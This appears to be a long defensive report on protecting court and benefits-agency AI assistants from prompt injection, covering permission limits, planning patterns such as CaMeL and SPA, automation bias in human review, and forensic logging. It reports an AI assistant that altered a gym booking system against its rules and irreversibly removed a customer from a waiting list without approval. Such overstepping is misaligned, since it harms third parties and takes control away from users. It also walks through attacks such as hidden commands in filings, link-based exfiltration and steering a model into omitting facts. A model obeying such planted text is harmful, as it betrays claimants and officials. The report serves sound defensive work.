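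The agencies describe an invented organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies recommend giving an agent access to only the resources and operations that a job needs, with credentials that expire when the job ends.

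If a caseworker can open 4,000 claimants' files and her assistant uses her login, one steered session could expose all of them. If the software instead gives the assistant access to a single file, and only while she has that case open, the same attack exposes one file. She can then no longer ask the assistant which of her claimants share a landlord, but an ordinary database search could find those claimants without passing anyone's letters to a model.

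Least privilege can also apply to parts of a record. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant that books appointments. The assistant needs to know when the user is free but not what her calendar entries say, so a developer can withhold the descriptions, where an outsider might have planted an instruction.

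### Links and invisible characters

Blocking the routes by which data can leave removes one of the three conditions for a leak. Both Copilot attacks used an approved Microsoft service, so a list of approved sites protects data only if none of those sites forwards requests to other sites. Software that loads no outside images and shows web addresses as plain text is safer.

Staff still need links to their own documents. The model can return "document 12, page 3", and ordinary code can check that the case contains that page and build the link. The model never writes a web address, so it can't put stolen data in one. Staff can no longer click links to outside sources, which is inconvenient for legal research but matters little for benefit claims.

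Outgoing letters need a similar check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a steered assistant could hide confidential data in a reply using characters that don't print, and that even a vigilant user might approve the reply. Code can strip these characters before anyone sees the draft, but it can't detect a secret that the model conveys through its choice of ordinary words.

### Actions that nobody can undo

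The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because planted text could lead the agent to treat a payment as routine.

An agent can also do irreversible harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal.

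Removing a name from a list would have been harmless if the gym's system had kept the old list. An agency can therefore reduce the number of approvals by making more actions reversible, for instance by saving earlier versions of each record and holding letters for an hour before posting them. If an office sends 300 letters a day, an official who spends 90 seconds approving each one needs 7.5 hours, roughly a full-time job, and may still not read them properly.

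Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against exempting messages to co-workers on the grounds that the data stays inside the organisation. A steered assistant could email a co-worker and ask her to approve something or ignore a security alert.

For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest having several agents approve. This may not help much against prompt injection. If planted text steers each of two agents into approving a harmful action 2 percent of the time, and they fail independently, both will approve it only 0.04 percent of the time. But if they run on the same model and read the same petition, text that steers one will probably steer the other, and both could approve it close to 2 percent of the time.

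### Planning before reading

Permissions limit what a steered model can do, but it can still choose its own steps within those limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns that work towards this.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
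| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer; code or another model combines the answers | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
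| "Dual LLM" | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a short program that calls tools and reading models | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that first interpreted the request |

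The map-reduce pattern suits ranking job applicants. If a separate model reads each CV and returns only years of experience and qualifications, one applicant can't disparage another or reorder the whole list, as they could if all the CVs shared a prompt. But an applicant can still get the model reading their own CV to report ten years of experience instead of five, and so get an interview that would have gone to someone else.

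Willison proposed the "dual LLM" pattern, which uses a planning model and a reading model. The planning model receives the official's request and the list of tools. Its plan might be to have the reading model find an email address in a letter, and then to send a message to that address, which the plan calls X. The reading model receives the letter but cannot send anything. A conventional program stores the address and inserts it when the message goes out, so the planning model never receives any words from the letter.

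Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Its planning model turns the trusted request into a program, and nothing in the documents can add a step to it. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it.

A plan can only be as definite as the request. An official who asks for a list of missing documents has specified the task, but one who writes "do whatever this letter asks" lets the letter's author choose it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action.

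Plans with conditions need extra care because an applicant's documents can influence which branch the program takes, even though she can't add a new one. For example, a program might ask for a doctor's letter if none is present and otherwise mark the file complete. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, tests defences against this kind of attack, called branch steering. An agency can limit the damage by making sure every branch leads to an acceptable result, so that none pays a claim solely because the reading model found the evidence sufficient.

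Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for particular applications. This approach suits courts and agencies, where much of the work is repetitive. For a letter that an office sends every day, a programmer can write the plan once and leave out the planning model.

### Tracking where a value came from

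A correct plan can still use a false value. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the attacker gets paid without having to plant a command, because the agent carries out exactly the steps the user wanted.

Their system, SPA, gives every value x two labels: C(x) for how confidential it is and I(x) for how far the system can trust its source. If each label is a level on a simple scale, then combining x and y into a new value z gives

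C(z) = max(C(x), C(y)) and I(z) = min(I(x), I(y)).

The new value, z, is as confidential as its most confidential input and as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. A tool may receive z only if z's confidentiality, C(z), is no higher than the tool's limit and its trustworthiness, I(z), is no lower than the tool's minimum. SPA checks the whole plan against these rules before anything runs.

If an applicant's letter has trust level 0 and the agency's template has level 1, a summary that combines them has level 0, and passing the text through a model does not raise it. SPA also stores the labels with its results, so an untrusted value is still untrusted when it is used later. In a case-management system that worked this way, the disability claimant's March summary would still have had its "from the applicant" label in November. But the label may be lost if an official copies the text into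 a new note and the record system does not preserve it.

Girrens and Wang contrast this with FIDES, an earlier system in which the planning model keeps working as results arrive. FIDES labels everything the planning model has seen. Once the model has seen an untrusted email, the software blocks any later action that requires trusted input. This is more flexible than fixing the plan in advance, but untrusted text can still influence which step the model tries next.

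Labels can't stop every leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, explains that most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of at least one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, each time they run. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a bidder who could extract one answer per email, such as whether a rival's price was above $500,000, could find the price to the nearest dollar in about 20 emails. An office can make this harder by limiting how often outside messages can start the assistant.

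### A letter to a benefits applicant

Suppose the disability agency builds an assistant that reads an application and drafts a letter asking for missing documents.

1. The official selects the claimant and the type of letter. The software opens that claimant's file alone and leaves out anything she may not see, such as an informant's report.
2. A plan that a programmer wrote in advance fixes the steps: check the uploads, list what is missing, look up the address, fill in the template and save a draft.
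3. A model with no tools reads each upload. For every required document it returns "present" or "missing" and, if present, a page number.
4. Code rejects any other kind of answer and labels the rest as coming from the applicant's files.
5. Code takes the address from the agency's register. The letter tool accepts an address only with the register's label, while the list of missing documents may come from the applicant's files.
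6. Code fills in the template and saves the draft. The official reads it and approves it for sending.

An attacker then hides text in an upload instructing the model to send the letter and a copy of the medical file to another address. The reading model may try to comply, but it has no tool for sending and no field for an address. Even if a programmer had included such a field by mistake, the letter tool would reject the address because of its label.

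| Property | Does the design guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| The letter goes to the registered address | Yes |
| The assistant opens no other claimant's file | Yes |
| Nothing goes out without an official's approval | Yes |
| The list of missing documents is correct | No; the model may mark a missing document as present |
| A summary of the claim would be fair | No; the model could leave out the wages |

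The three guarantees assume that the code works and that the permissions and labels are correct. The register is the most likely weak point, because claimants move house and the agency has to accept new addresses from them. If anyone with a claimant's password can change her address on the portal, an attacker can change it first and then receive the letter. Someone has to verify the change before the software labels the new address as trusted.

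No label can guarantee a fair summary, because fairness does not depend on where the information came from. If the agency also used the assistant to summarise claims, the March summary that left out the wages would pass the label check, because everything in it came from the applicant's file and was correctly labelled. The agency could forbid summaries based on untrusted text, but then it could not summarise applications.

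### The price in completed tasks

Girrens and Wang measured the drawbacks of SPA's origin checks on the 97 office tasks in AgentDojo, which Liu also used to test detectors. They ran 949 attacks on each version of SPA. In a second test, they split each task into several linked requests, so that later steps depended on saved results.

| Test | Origin checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
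|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On single requests, the checks stopped the four attacks that had still succeeded but reduced the share of completed tasks by 24 percentage points. In an office with 1,000 such tasks, staff would have to do another 240 by hand, which would take 40 hours at ten minutes each.

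The test probably understates the benefit of the checks, which looks too small here to justify their drawbacks. The attacks were planted instructions, and fixing the plan in advance already stops most of those. The checks are more useful against false values, such as the account number on the invoice, but the test was not designed to measure that. The 0.2 percent figure for linked requests overstates the danger because it includes two runs that the benchmark recorded as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

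The checks block some legitimate tasks partly because they are coarse. SPA sets one minimum trust level for each tool, so a single untrusted value blocks the whole action. If the tool required trusted input, SPA would reject the benefits letter because the list of missing documents comes from the applicant's files. The example uses a separate rule for the address, which CaMeL allows. But someone has to write the rules for every tool, and one wrong or missing rule can undo the guarantee. Girrens and Wang suggest separate rules for each input to recover some of the lost tasks.

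A stricter version of SPA also hid the descriptions of available tools from the planning model, in case an attacker had written one. With the origin checks on, this version completed only 6.7 percent of single requests. About three quarters of its runs failed because the software could not match the tools in the plan to the real ones.

These completion rates come from one small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and a better planning model might complete many more tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* compared nine planning models and found that task completion depended mainly on the planner. If an agency's programmers write the plan for one repeated letter, they avoid most planning failures, so SPA's rates are a poor guide to how often the agency's assistant would finish the task.

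The attack figures also call for caution. Ma and colleagues report that tests with fixed attacks, such as AgentDojo's, often make defences look stronger than they are. Many of the defences they tested were insecure or made the agent considerably less useful, although some designs that restrict an agent's actions held up against adaptive attacks.

Strict isolation may also be the wrong standard for a useful agent. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that such an agent has to let outside text influence what it does, and may have to disclose some of the user's data. He proposes comparing it to an imaginary agent with the same plan and controls, whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure in this sense if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. Dongol proved this property for some designs and refuted it for others, using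 software that checks each step of a proof. The definition sensibly separates the harm done by steering from disclosures the task already requires. But it covers only leaks, so an agent could meet it and still write a slanted summary.

### Fixed answers and blocked phrases

In its note on hidden commands, Brazil's judicial council (CNJ) also recommends limiting the form of the answer. Tools that summarise case files should use fixed fields for the main facts, requests, legal grounds, relevant documents, points in dispute and any uncertainties. Each entry should preferably cite the filing, page or passage that supports it. A tool that classifies cases should give its suggested category, its confidence, the evidence it used and the alternatives.

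CNJ also recommends blocking answers that don't fit the tool's purpose. If a court uses a tool only to summarise or sort cases, its answers should not contain phrases such as "I grant the request" or "I convict". The software can withhold such an answer or send it to a person for mandatory review. In Campinas, hidden text told an AI agent to grant free legal aid. Blocking would catch a crude attack like that if the model simply wrote out an order granting the aid.

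The block has to allow for quotation, because a summary of an appeal has to include what the lower court decided and may quote a phrase that the filter forbids. The rule also can't apply to every function of a system such as STJ Logos, which helps judges draft decisions, because "I grant the request" is an expected phrase in a draft ruling.

Page citations make some errors easy to catch. If an entry quotes a sentence from page 14, code can check that the sentence is there, but the check won't reveal that page 15 contradicts the quote. CNJ describes a similar limit in output filters, which catch leaks better than subtle distortion.

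Well-chosen fields can make omissions easier to catch. If the form has a field for regular income, the model has to enter an amount and a page number, or "none found". "None found" is a definite claim that an official can check against the bank statements in a minute or two.

A form works only for facts that its designer anticipated. A claimant may mention that she is losing her sight and can't read letters, which is important but fits none of the usual fields. Adding a box for other matters solves that problem, but it also gives a steered model somewhere to write whatever the attacker wants.

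CNJ's phased plan starts with basic output controls and adds fixed fields and citations later. CNJ warns that adopting everything at once could strain budgets and lead courts to comply only formally.

### Tasks that may not need an agent

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice excludes most benefit claims, which contain medical records, and many court files. But the agencies are mainly concerned with systems that choose their own steps and work without continuous human intervention. The benefits assistant has little of this autonomy because it follows steps set by a programmer and produces only a draft, but the data it handles is just as sensitive.

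They also recommend considering simpler solutions first. The agency might not need a model to find missing documents if its portal had a separate upload box for each required document and rejected incomplete applications. The portal couldn't verify that the file in the box marked "doctor's letter" was from a doctor, but a clerk could check that when she opened the claim.

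## What human reviewers catch and miss

The assistant that drafts letters for the benefits agency sends nothing without an official's approval. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the official does before approving. Institutions use "human review" to mean at least three tasks: approving the model's output, checking it against the source, and deciding the case before seeing the output.

### Approving, checking and deciding first

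Suppose the official's task is to approve the summary of the disability application that leaves out the wages. She checks whether the summary makes sense. It does, and every sentence in it is true. She can't object to the missing wages because nothing in front of her mentions them.

If she is asked to check the summary, she can look up each of its claims in the file. This would expose an invented quotation or a wrong date, but every claim in this summary would pass. She could instead read the bank statements and ask whether the summary has left out anything important. She would then find the wages, but this would take almost as long as working without a model. An instruction to "verify the summary" doesn't say which method to use, and the first is much quicker.

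If she decides first, she reads the file, notes that the applicant earns $900 a month, and only then opens the summary, where the omission is obvious. The hidden line has no effect on her because she reads the page as displayed, much as the Connecticut judge read Elliott's motion on paper. But she has to read the original documents. If she starts from an earlier case note, such as the one saved in March, she may repeat the model's omission.

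| Result of the steering | Approving the output | Checking against the source | Deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary tool writes an order granting the request | Probably catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The summary misstates what a document contains | Catches it only if it looks odd | Catches it | Catches it if she read that document |
| The summary omits a damaging fact | Misses it | Catches it only by starting from the file | Catches it if she noticed the fact |
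| A weaker candidate tops the ranking | Misses it | Catches it by comparing CVs | Probably catches it |
| The model repeats a false claim from the applicant's letter | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Some American public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One complained that AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal research services, often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. A lawyer can catch that error by reading the cited case, but she has no citation to check when the tool leaves out a relevant case.

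### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other available evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An official who approves the summary that leaves out the wages makes an error of omission. Most of the experiments with planted errors measured errors of commission, and none involved an attacker.

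*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial in Pakistan that Qazi, Ali and colleagues registered in *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

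The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations were sound. If the errors lowered scores only in the three affected cases, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may not have seen the errors. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so part of the difference may come from physicians losing good advice instead of following bad advice.

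A trial reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions beforehand, so they could set each caseworker's chatbot to be right between 53 and 100 percent of the time.

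On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers were right 38 percent of the time. A correct suggestion raised this by 35 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 18. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds, but only four questions counted as easy.

The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. The chatbots' suggestions still raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49 to 70 percent, so an agency that withdrew such a tool because of its errors might well end up with more wrong answers. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly.

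*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, gave 528 online participants in the United States four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview for a job. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from another racial group. For high-status jobs, participants chose more white than non-white candidates 49 percent of the time when they saw no recommendations. This rose to 90 percent when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the non-white candidates. The recommendations also influenced participants who considered them poor.

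The four candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the recommendations were not ignoring contrary evidence. The study therefore shows how easily a suggestion settles a choice between near equals, which is not quite automation bias. But candidates near the cutoff of a shortlist are also near equals, and that is where a manipulated ranking does its damage. A reviewer who sees one set of CVs also cannot notice a pattern that appears only across many sets.

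*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the largest effects, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The system was simulated and was not a language model, but the radiologists had the image in front of them the whole time, which suggests that having the source open does not guarantee an independent check.

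### What changes when an attacker causes the error

In these experiments, half the advice was wrong for the physicians who received errors, and 30 percent was wrong for the radiologists after the first ten images. The STJ's search confirmed hidden commands in only about one filing in 150,000. At that rate, an official who reviewed 5,000 filings a year would meet about one such filing in 30 years. The participants had many opportunities to become suspicious, but she would have little reason to. She would also come to trust a model that is right in every case except the attacker's. In the caseworkers' trial, a chatbot with one wrong answer in 45 counted as high quality.

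An attacker can also choose errors that a reviewer is unlikely to notice. The errors planted in the physicians' recommendations were clinically significant, and a knowledgeable reader could in principle spot them in the text, unlike a missing fact. Both differences suggest that reviewers would do worse against an attacker than against the planted errors.

Other differences suggest that officials might catch more than the participants did. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, while an official has the file and the rule book. The official also signs the decision, which someone may appeal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and accountability. Some of the participants were also not paying much attention, though an overworked official might be no more attentive. Nearly 37 percent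 of the caseworkers failed a difficult attention check, and Wilson and colleagues had to discard 15 percent of their original hiring rounds because participants had chosen a candidate whose CV was for a different occupation.

One trial in ordinary medical practice found less influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians with and without a chatbot's assistance, and found that the two sets could not be reliably told apart. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale. But the trial describes no planted errors, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have handled a wrong assessment.

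The best evidence on judges concerns productivity. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) studied 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, a second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and a third received only the general course. A district with median exposure to judges who had both JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The researchers planted no errors, so the study does not measure automation bias. Appeals would also be a poor measure of steering, because a losing party who doesn't know that a summary omitted her evidence may not appeal on that ground.

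*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies that found anchoring among judges, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer they see. A draft ruling could become such an anchor if a judge sees it before reading the case.

### The dispute over human oversight

Many institutions respond to these risks by requiring a person to review the output. A 2025 resolution, for example, requires Brazil's courts to supervise AI effectively. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that such rules can legitimise flawed government systems. If officials cannot reliably correct a system's errors, requiring them to review its output makes the system easier to defend but not much safer. It may also shift blame to the official who signed, although other people chose the system and set her workload. On this view, an agency should have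 to show that its review works before relying on it.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a person's, but the difference disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final word, even if the review was minimal. A court could therefore gain most of the public acceptance that human review brings without paying for careful review.

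Brazilian judicial bodies disagree about how much review can do. CIJMG's note to judges in Minas Gerais claims that a judge's staff neutralise any injections that get past the filters when they read the model's text critically and validate all of it. That is too optimistic, because validating the text does not reveal what the model left out. A month later the national council, Conselho Nacional de Justiça, took a more cautious position, which the experiments support better. It calls human supervision central but insufficient, and warns that supervision can become a formality without training, logs, references to sources and markers for suspicious or uncertain passages, especially where caseloads are high.

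The Minas Gerais note also includes a defensive prompt for judges. If the model finds a planted command, the prompt instructs it to add a separate section to its draft that condemns the party, imposes the maximum fine and reports the lawyer. If the model flagged a command that wasn't there, the judge would receive a finished accusation and might approve it as readily as any other draft. It would be much safer for the judge to first ask the party about the hidden text, as the note also suggests.

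Defenders of human oversight reply that much of this evidence concerns badly designed review. They have some support, but it is stronger for some changes to the review process than for others.

*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. An official who decides every case first saves little time, so an agency could instead require this for a random 5 percent of cases. A single steered file would have a 5 percent chance of being selected, but if a law firm's template put the same hidden line into 60 cases, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one got an independent decision. The software must withhold the output until the official has recorded her decision, or she may look at it first.

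Source links help mainly when they make checking easy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer takes much less effort than doing the task alone. Gosciak and colleagues suggested giving caseworkers verbatim quotations from the policy, but had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy. The page references that Brazil's council recommends may draw officials' attention away from pages the summary doesn't cite. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) addresses this by showing reviewers possible omissions as well as unsupported claims. But if a model compiles the list of omissions, planted text could steer that model too.

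Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a coloured light and score for each recommendation, produced by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The rating models could recognise medical mistakes using what they had learned in training, but a model could not learn from training that a claimant earns $900 a month. It would have to read the claimant's bank statements, and might then also read any line an attacker had hidden in them.

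Workload limits what reviewers can catch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If an official can approve a summary with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the agency is discouraging corrections. Reviewers are also often short of time. The STJ makes about 95 decisions per judge per day, which would give each judge roughly five minutes per decision in an eight-hour day, though their staff share the work. Nobody can check a long case file in that time, so a rule requiring full review would also require more staff or fewer cases.

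The evidence on training is mixed. Twenty hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. JudgeGPT's specific training shifted judges towards improving text and summarising, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. That should reduce the harm from invented law, but summarising the parties' filings is also the task most exposed to planted text. Experience with failures may be more useful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students. Those who had repeatedly met invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. But these are self-reports, and students who check carefully may notice more invented citations.

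Officials' satisfaction with a tool doesn't show whether it improves results. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a model that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims in Colorado. Staff rated it highly, and its questions were better than those in historical cases. Only a comparison with colleagues in the same trial who had no AI revealed that staff who used the model did no better and worked no faster.

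Green is right about rules that only require a person to be present. Studies of redesigned review justify keeping people involved, but the gains were modest and nobody in the studies was trying to deceive the reviewer.

### Adding up the safeguards

Institutions usually combine human review with screening and models that resist planted instructions. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose attackers submit 100 documents with planted instructions. Screening stops 80, and the model follows the instructions in 10 percent of the remaining 20, which produces two steered outputs. If reviewers miss 70 percent of steered outputs, an average of 1.4 attempts succeed.

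If the model instead follows half of the instructions that pass screening, and reviewers who see only summaries miss 95 percent of the steered outputs, 9.5 attempts succeed.

| Stage | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Pass screening | 20 | 20 |
| Steer the model | 2 | 10 |
| Get past the reviewer | 1.4 | 9.5 |

Both cases can describe the same screening software and the same model. Suppose the agency tests the two separately on the same 100 documents. Twenty pass the screening, and ten steer the model when it receives all 100 unscreened. Multiplying 20 percent by 10 percent gives two steered outputs, but this is correct only if the documents that pass screening are exactly as likely as the rest to steer the model. The separate tests are consistent with any number from zero, if the screening blocks all ten documents that steer the model, to ten,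 if it lets them all through.

With N attempts, the expected number of successes is

N × P(S) × P(F | S) × P(M | S and F),

where S means that the document passes screening, F that the model follows it, and M that the reviewer misses the result. The agency needs the model's failure rate on documents that have passed screening, and the reviewers' failure rate on outputs steered by those documents. Rates measured on other material can be far off.

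These failures are likely to occur together. An attacker with the skill and patience to get past a filter probably also tests the wording on a model. The EchoLeak researchers, for example, found a gap in each of Microsoft's protections. The Minas Gerais note suggests having a second AI audit the first, but the same planted text may steer both. An official who knows that software has screened a file may read it less carefully. An attacker who expects a human reviewer will ask the model to quietly leave something out rather than to grant the claim.

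The dependence could also help the agency. A detector trained on the most effective attacks might stop the ones that would have steered the model, so fewer than 1.4 attempts would succeed. The agency can find out by mixing test files with planted text into the reviewers' ordinary work, running them through the whole process, and stopping them before they affect a real claimant. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 steered summaries, the true rate is probably between about 20 and 40 percent, which is precise enough to show whether the agency can rely on them. The test files would also give officials practice with a kind of error that most of them would otherwise almost never see.

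## Logs, incident response and legal duties

If a steered summary gets past every safeguard, someone may still discover it months later, as the third official did when she found the disability claimant's wages in the bank statements. She then needs to know whether the hidden line caused the omission or the model made an ordinary mistake. She can find out only if the agency kept the right records in March, before anyone suspected a problem.

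### What to keep

| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Original file and its hash | Whether anyone has altered the file since it arrived |
| Extracted text | What the model received, as opposed to what the official saw |
| Retrieved passages and their sources | Whether planted text came from another document |
| Versions of the model and the standing instructions, with settings | How to recreate the March conditions |
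| Output as the model returned it | What the model wrote before anyone edited it |
| Alerts and removed passages | Whether the software noticed anything |
| Reviewer's edits, and which originals she opened | Whether a person added, corrected or missed the error |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file changes the code, so a matching hash shows that the PDF is the one the claimant uploaded. The agency should store the hashes where the people who handle the files can't edit them, since an insider could otherwise replace both a file and its hash.

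Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) recommends most of these records in its June 2026 note on hidden commands. It also recommends that the log identify the user and link each answer to the passage it is based on. Its lists omit the reviewer's edits, which matter once several people have handled a file. For example, the words "no earnings" in the November review could have come from the model or the official, and an investigator would have to compare the saved output with the final text to tell which.

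### An investigation, step by step

Suppose the agency kept everything in the table.

1. Preserve. The official copies the PDF, the logs and both case notes to storage that nobody can edit, and suspends automatic deletion. She asks the software's supplier to keep its records too. She does all this before contacting the claimant.
2. Contain. She takes the PDF and the notes out of the collection that the assistant searches. If the assistant can send data or change records, IT staff disconnect those tools and replace its credentials.
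3. Rerun. IT staff give the March version of the model the March prompt many times, with and without the hidden line.
4. Compare. They count how often each set of summaries leaves out the wages.
5. Find affected decisions. They search for other files containing the same line, and for every later answer or note that relied on the March summary.
6. Notify and correct. The agency tells the claimant and the housing office what it found, and makes each affected decision again from the original documents.

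The rerun should take place on a separate system without live tools. In forensic experiments by Breitinger and colleagues, a planted note made a model contact an outside address, and rerunning that model with a network connection could repeat the attack. The prompt should also contain the passages stored in March, because a new search of the collection may return different ones. Nobody would then be able to tell whether the different passages or the missing line changed the summary.

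Step 5 mostly determines how much damage the agency can repair. In the earlier example, staff asked about a poisoned rule 1,000 times a year. A log of retrieved passages would identify the answers to those questions. Without the log, the agency would have to recheck every decision in the programme or leave the errors in place.

A steered output doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. For example, a judge may have read the petition herself and ignored the summary. A record that she opened the petition supports this but doesn't prove it, since people sometimes open documents without reading them.

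CNJ wants courts' incident procedures to cover hidden commands, leaks, poisoned reference collections and failures to separate suspicious text. For security incidents, it refers courts to an existing resolution (396/2021) on response teams and, where appropriate, reporting to a central body for the judiciary. Bush and Gray advise companies to test their incident plans and to include any notices they must give regulators, contract partners and insurers.

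### Why one changed rerun proves little

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can write different summaries of the same file. Suppose it omits the wages from 30 percent of its summaries whether or not the hidden line is present. If the investigators have a summary that omits the wages and rerun the model once without the line, the new summary will include the wages 70 percent of the time by chance alone.

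A few reruns can't show that the line caused the omission either. If the model omits the wages in three of five runs with the line and one of five without it, the line looks harmful. But even if the line had no effect, chance alone would put at least three of those four omissions in the group with the line about 26 percent of the time.

Running each version 50 times gives a much clearer answer. If the model omits the wages in 41 runs with the line (82 percent) and 6 without it (12 percent), the difference is 70 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 56 to 84.

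That settles whether the line can steer the model. Whether it caused the omission in March is a separate question. If a is the omission rate with the line and b the rate without it, the probability that the line caused a particular omission is

(a − b) / a = (0.82 − 0.12) / 0.82 ≈ 0.85,

provided the line never makes the model include wages that it would otherwise have left out. So there is still about a 15 percent chance that the claimant's hidden line made no difference to the March summary.

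Any change to a prompt, even removing a harmless sentence, can alter the output, so the investigators should test a third version with neutral text of the same length in place of the hidden line. They should also keep the March settings, because a rerun with less randomness, which many systems allow, wouldn't show how often the model omitted wages under normal conditions.

The CNJ wants courts to preserve enough evidence for controlled reprocessing, but its note does not mention chance variation or specify how many runs a court needs. A court that ran the model only once with the attacker's text and once without it could easily attribute a difference in output to the wrong cause. This matters more for deciding whether to reopen a ruling than for punishing the filer, because judges have punished the attempt itself.

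### Certifying a detection in the case file

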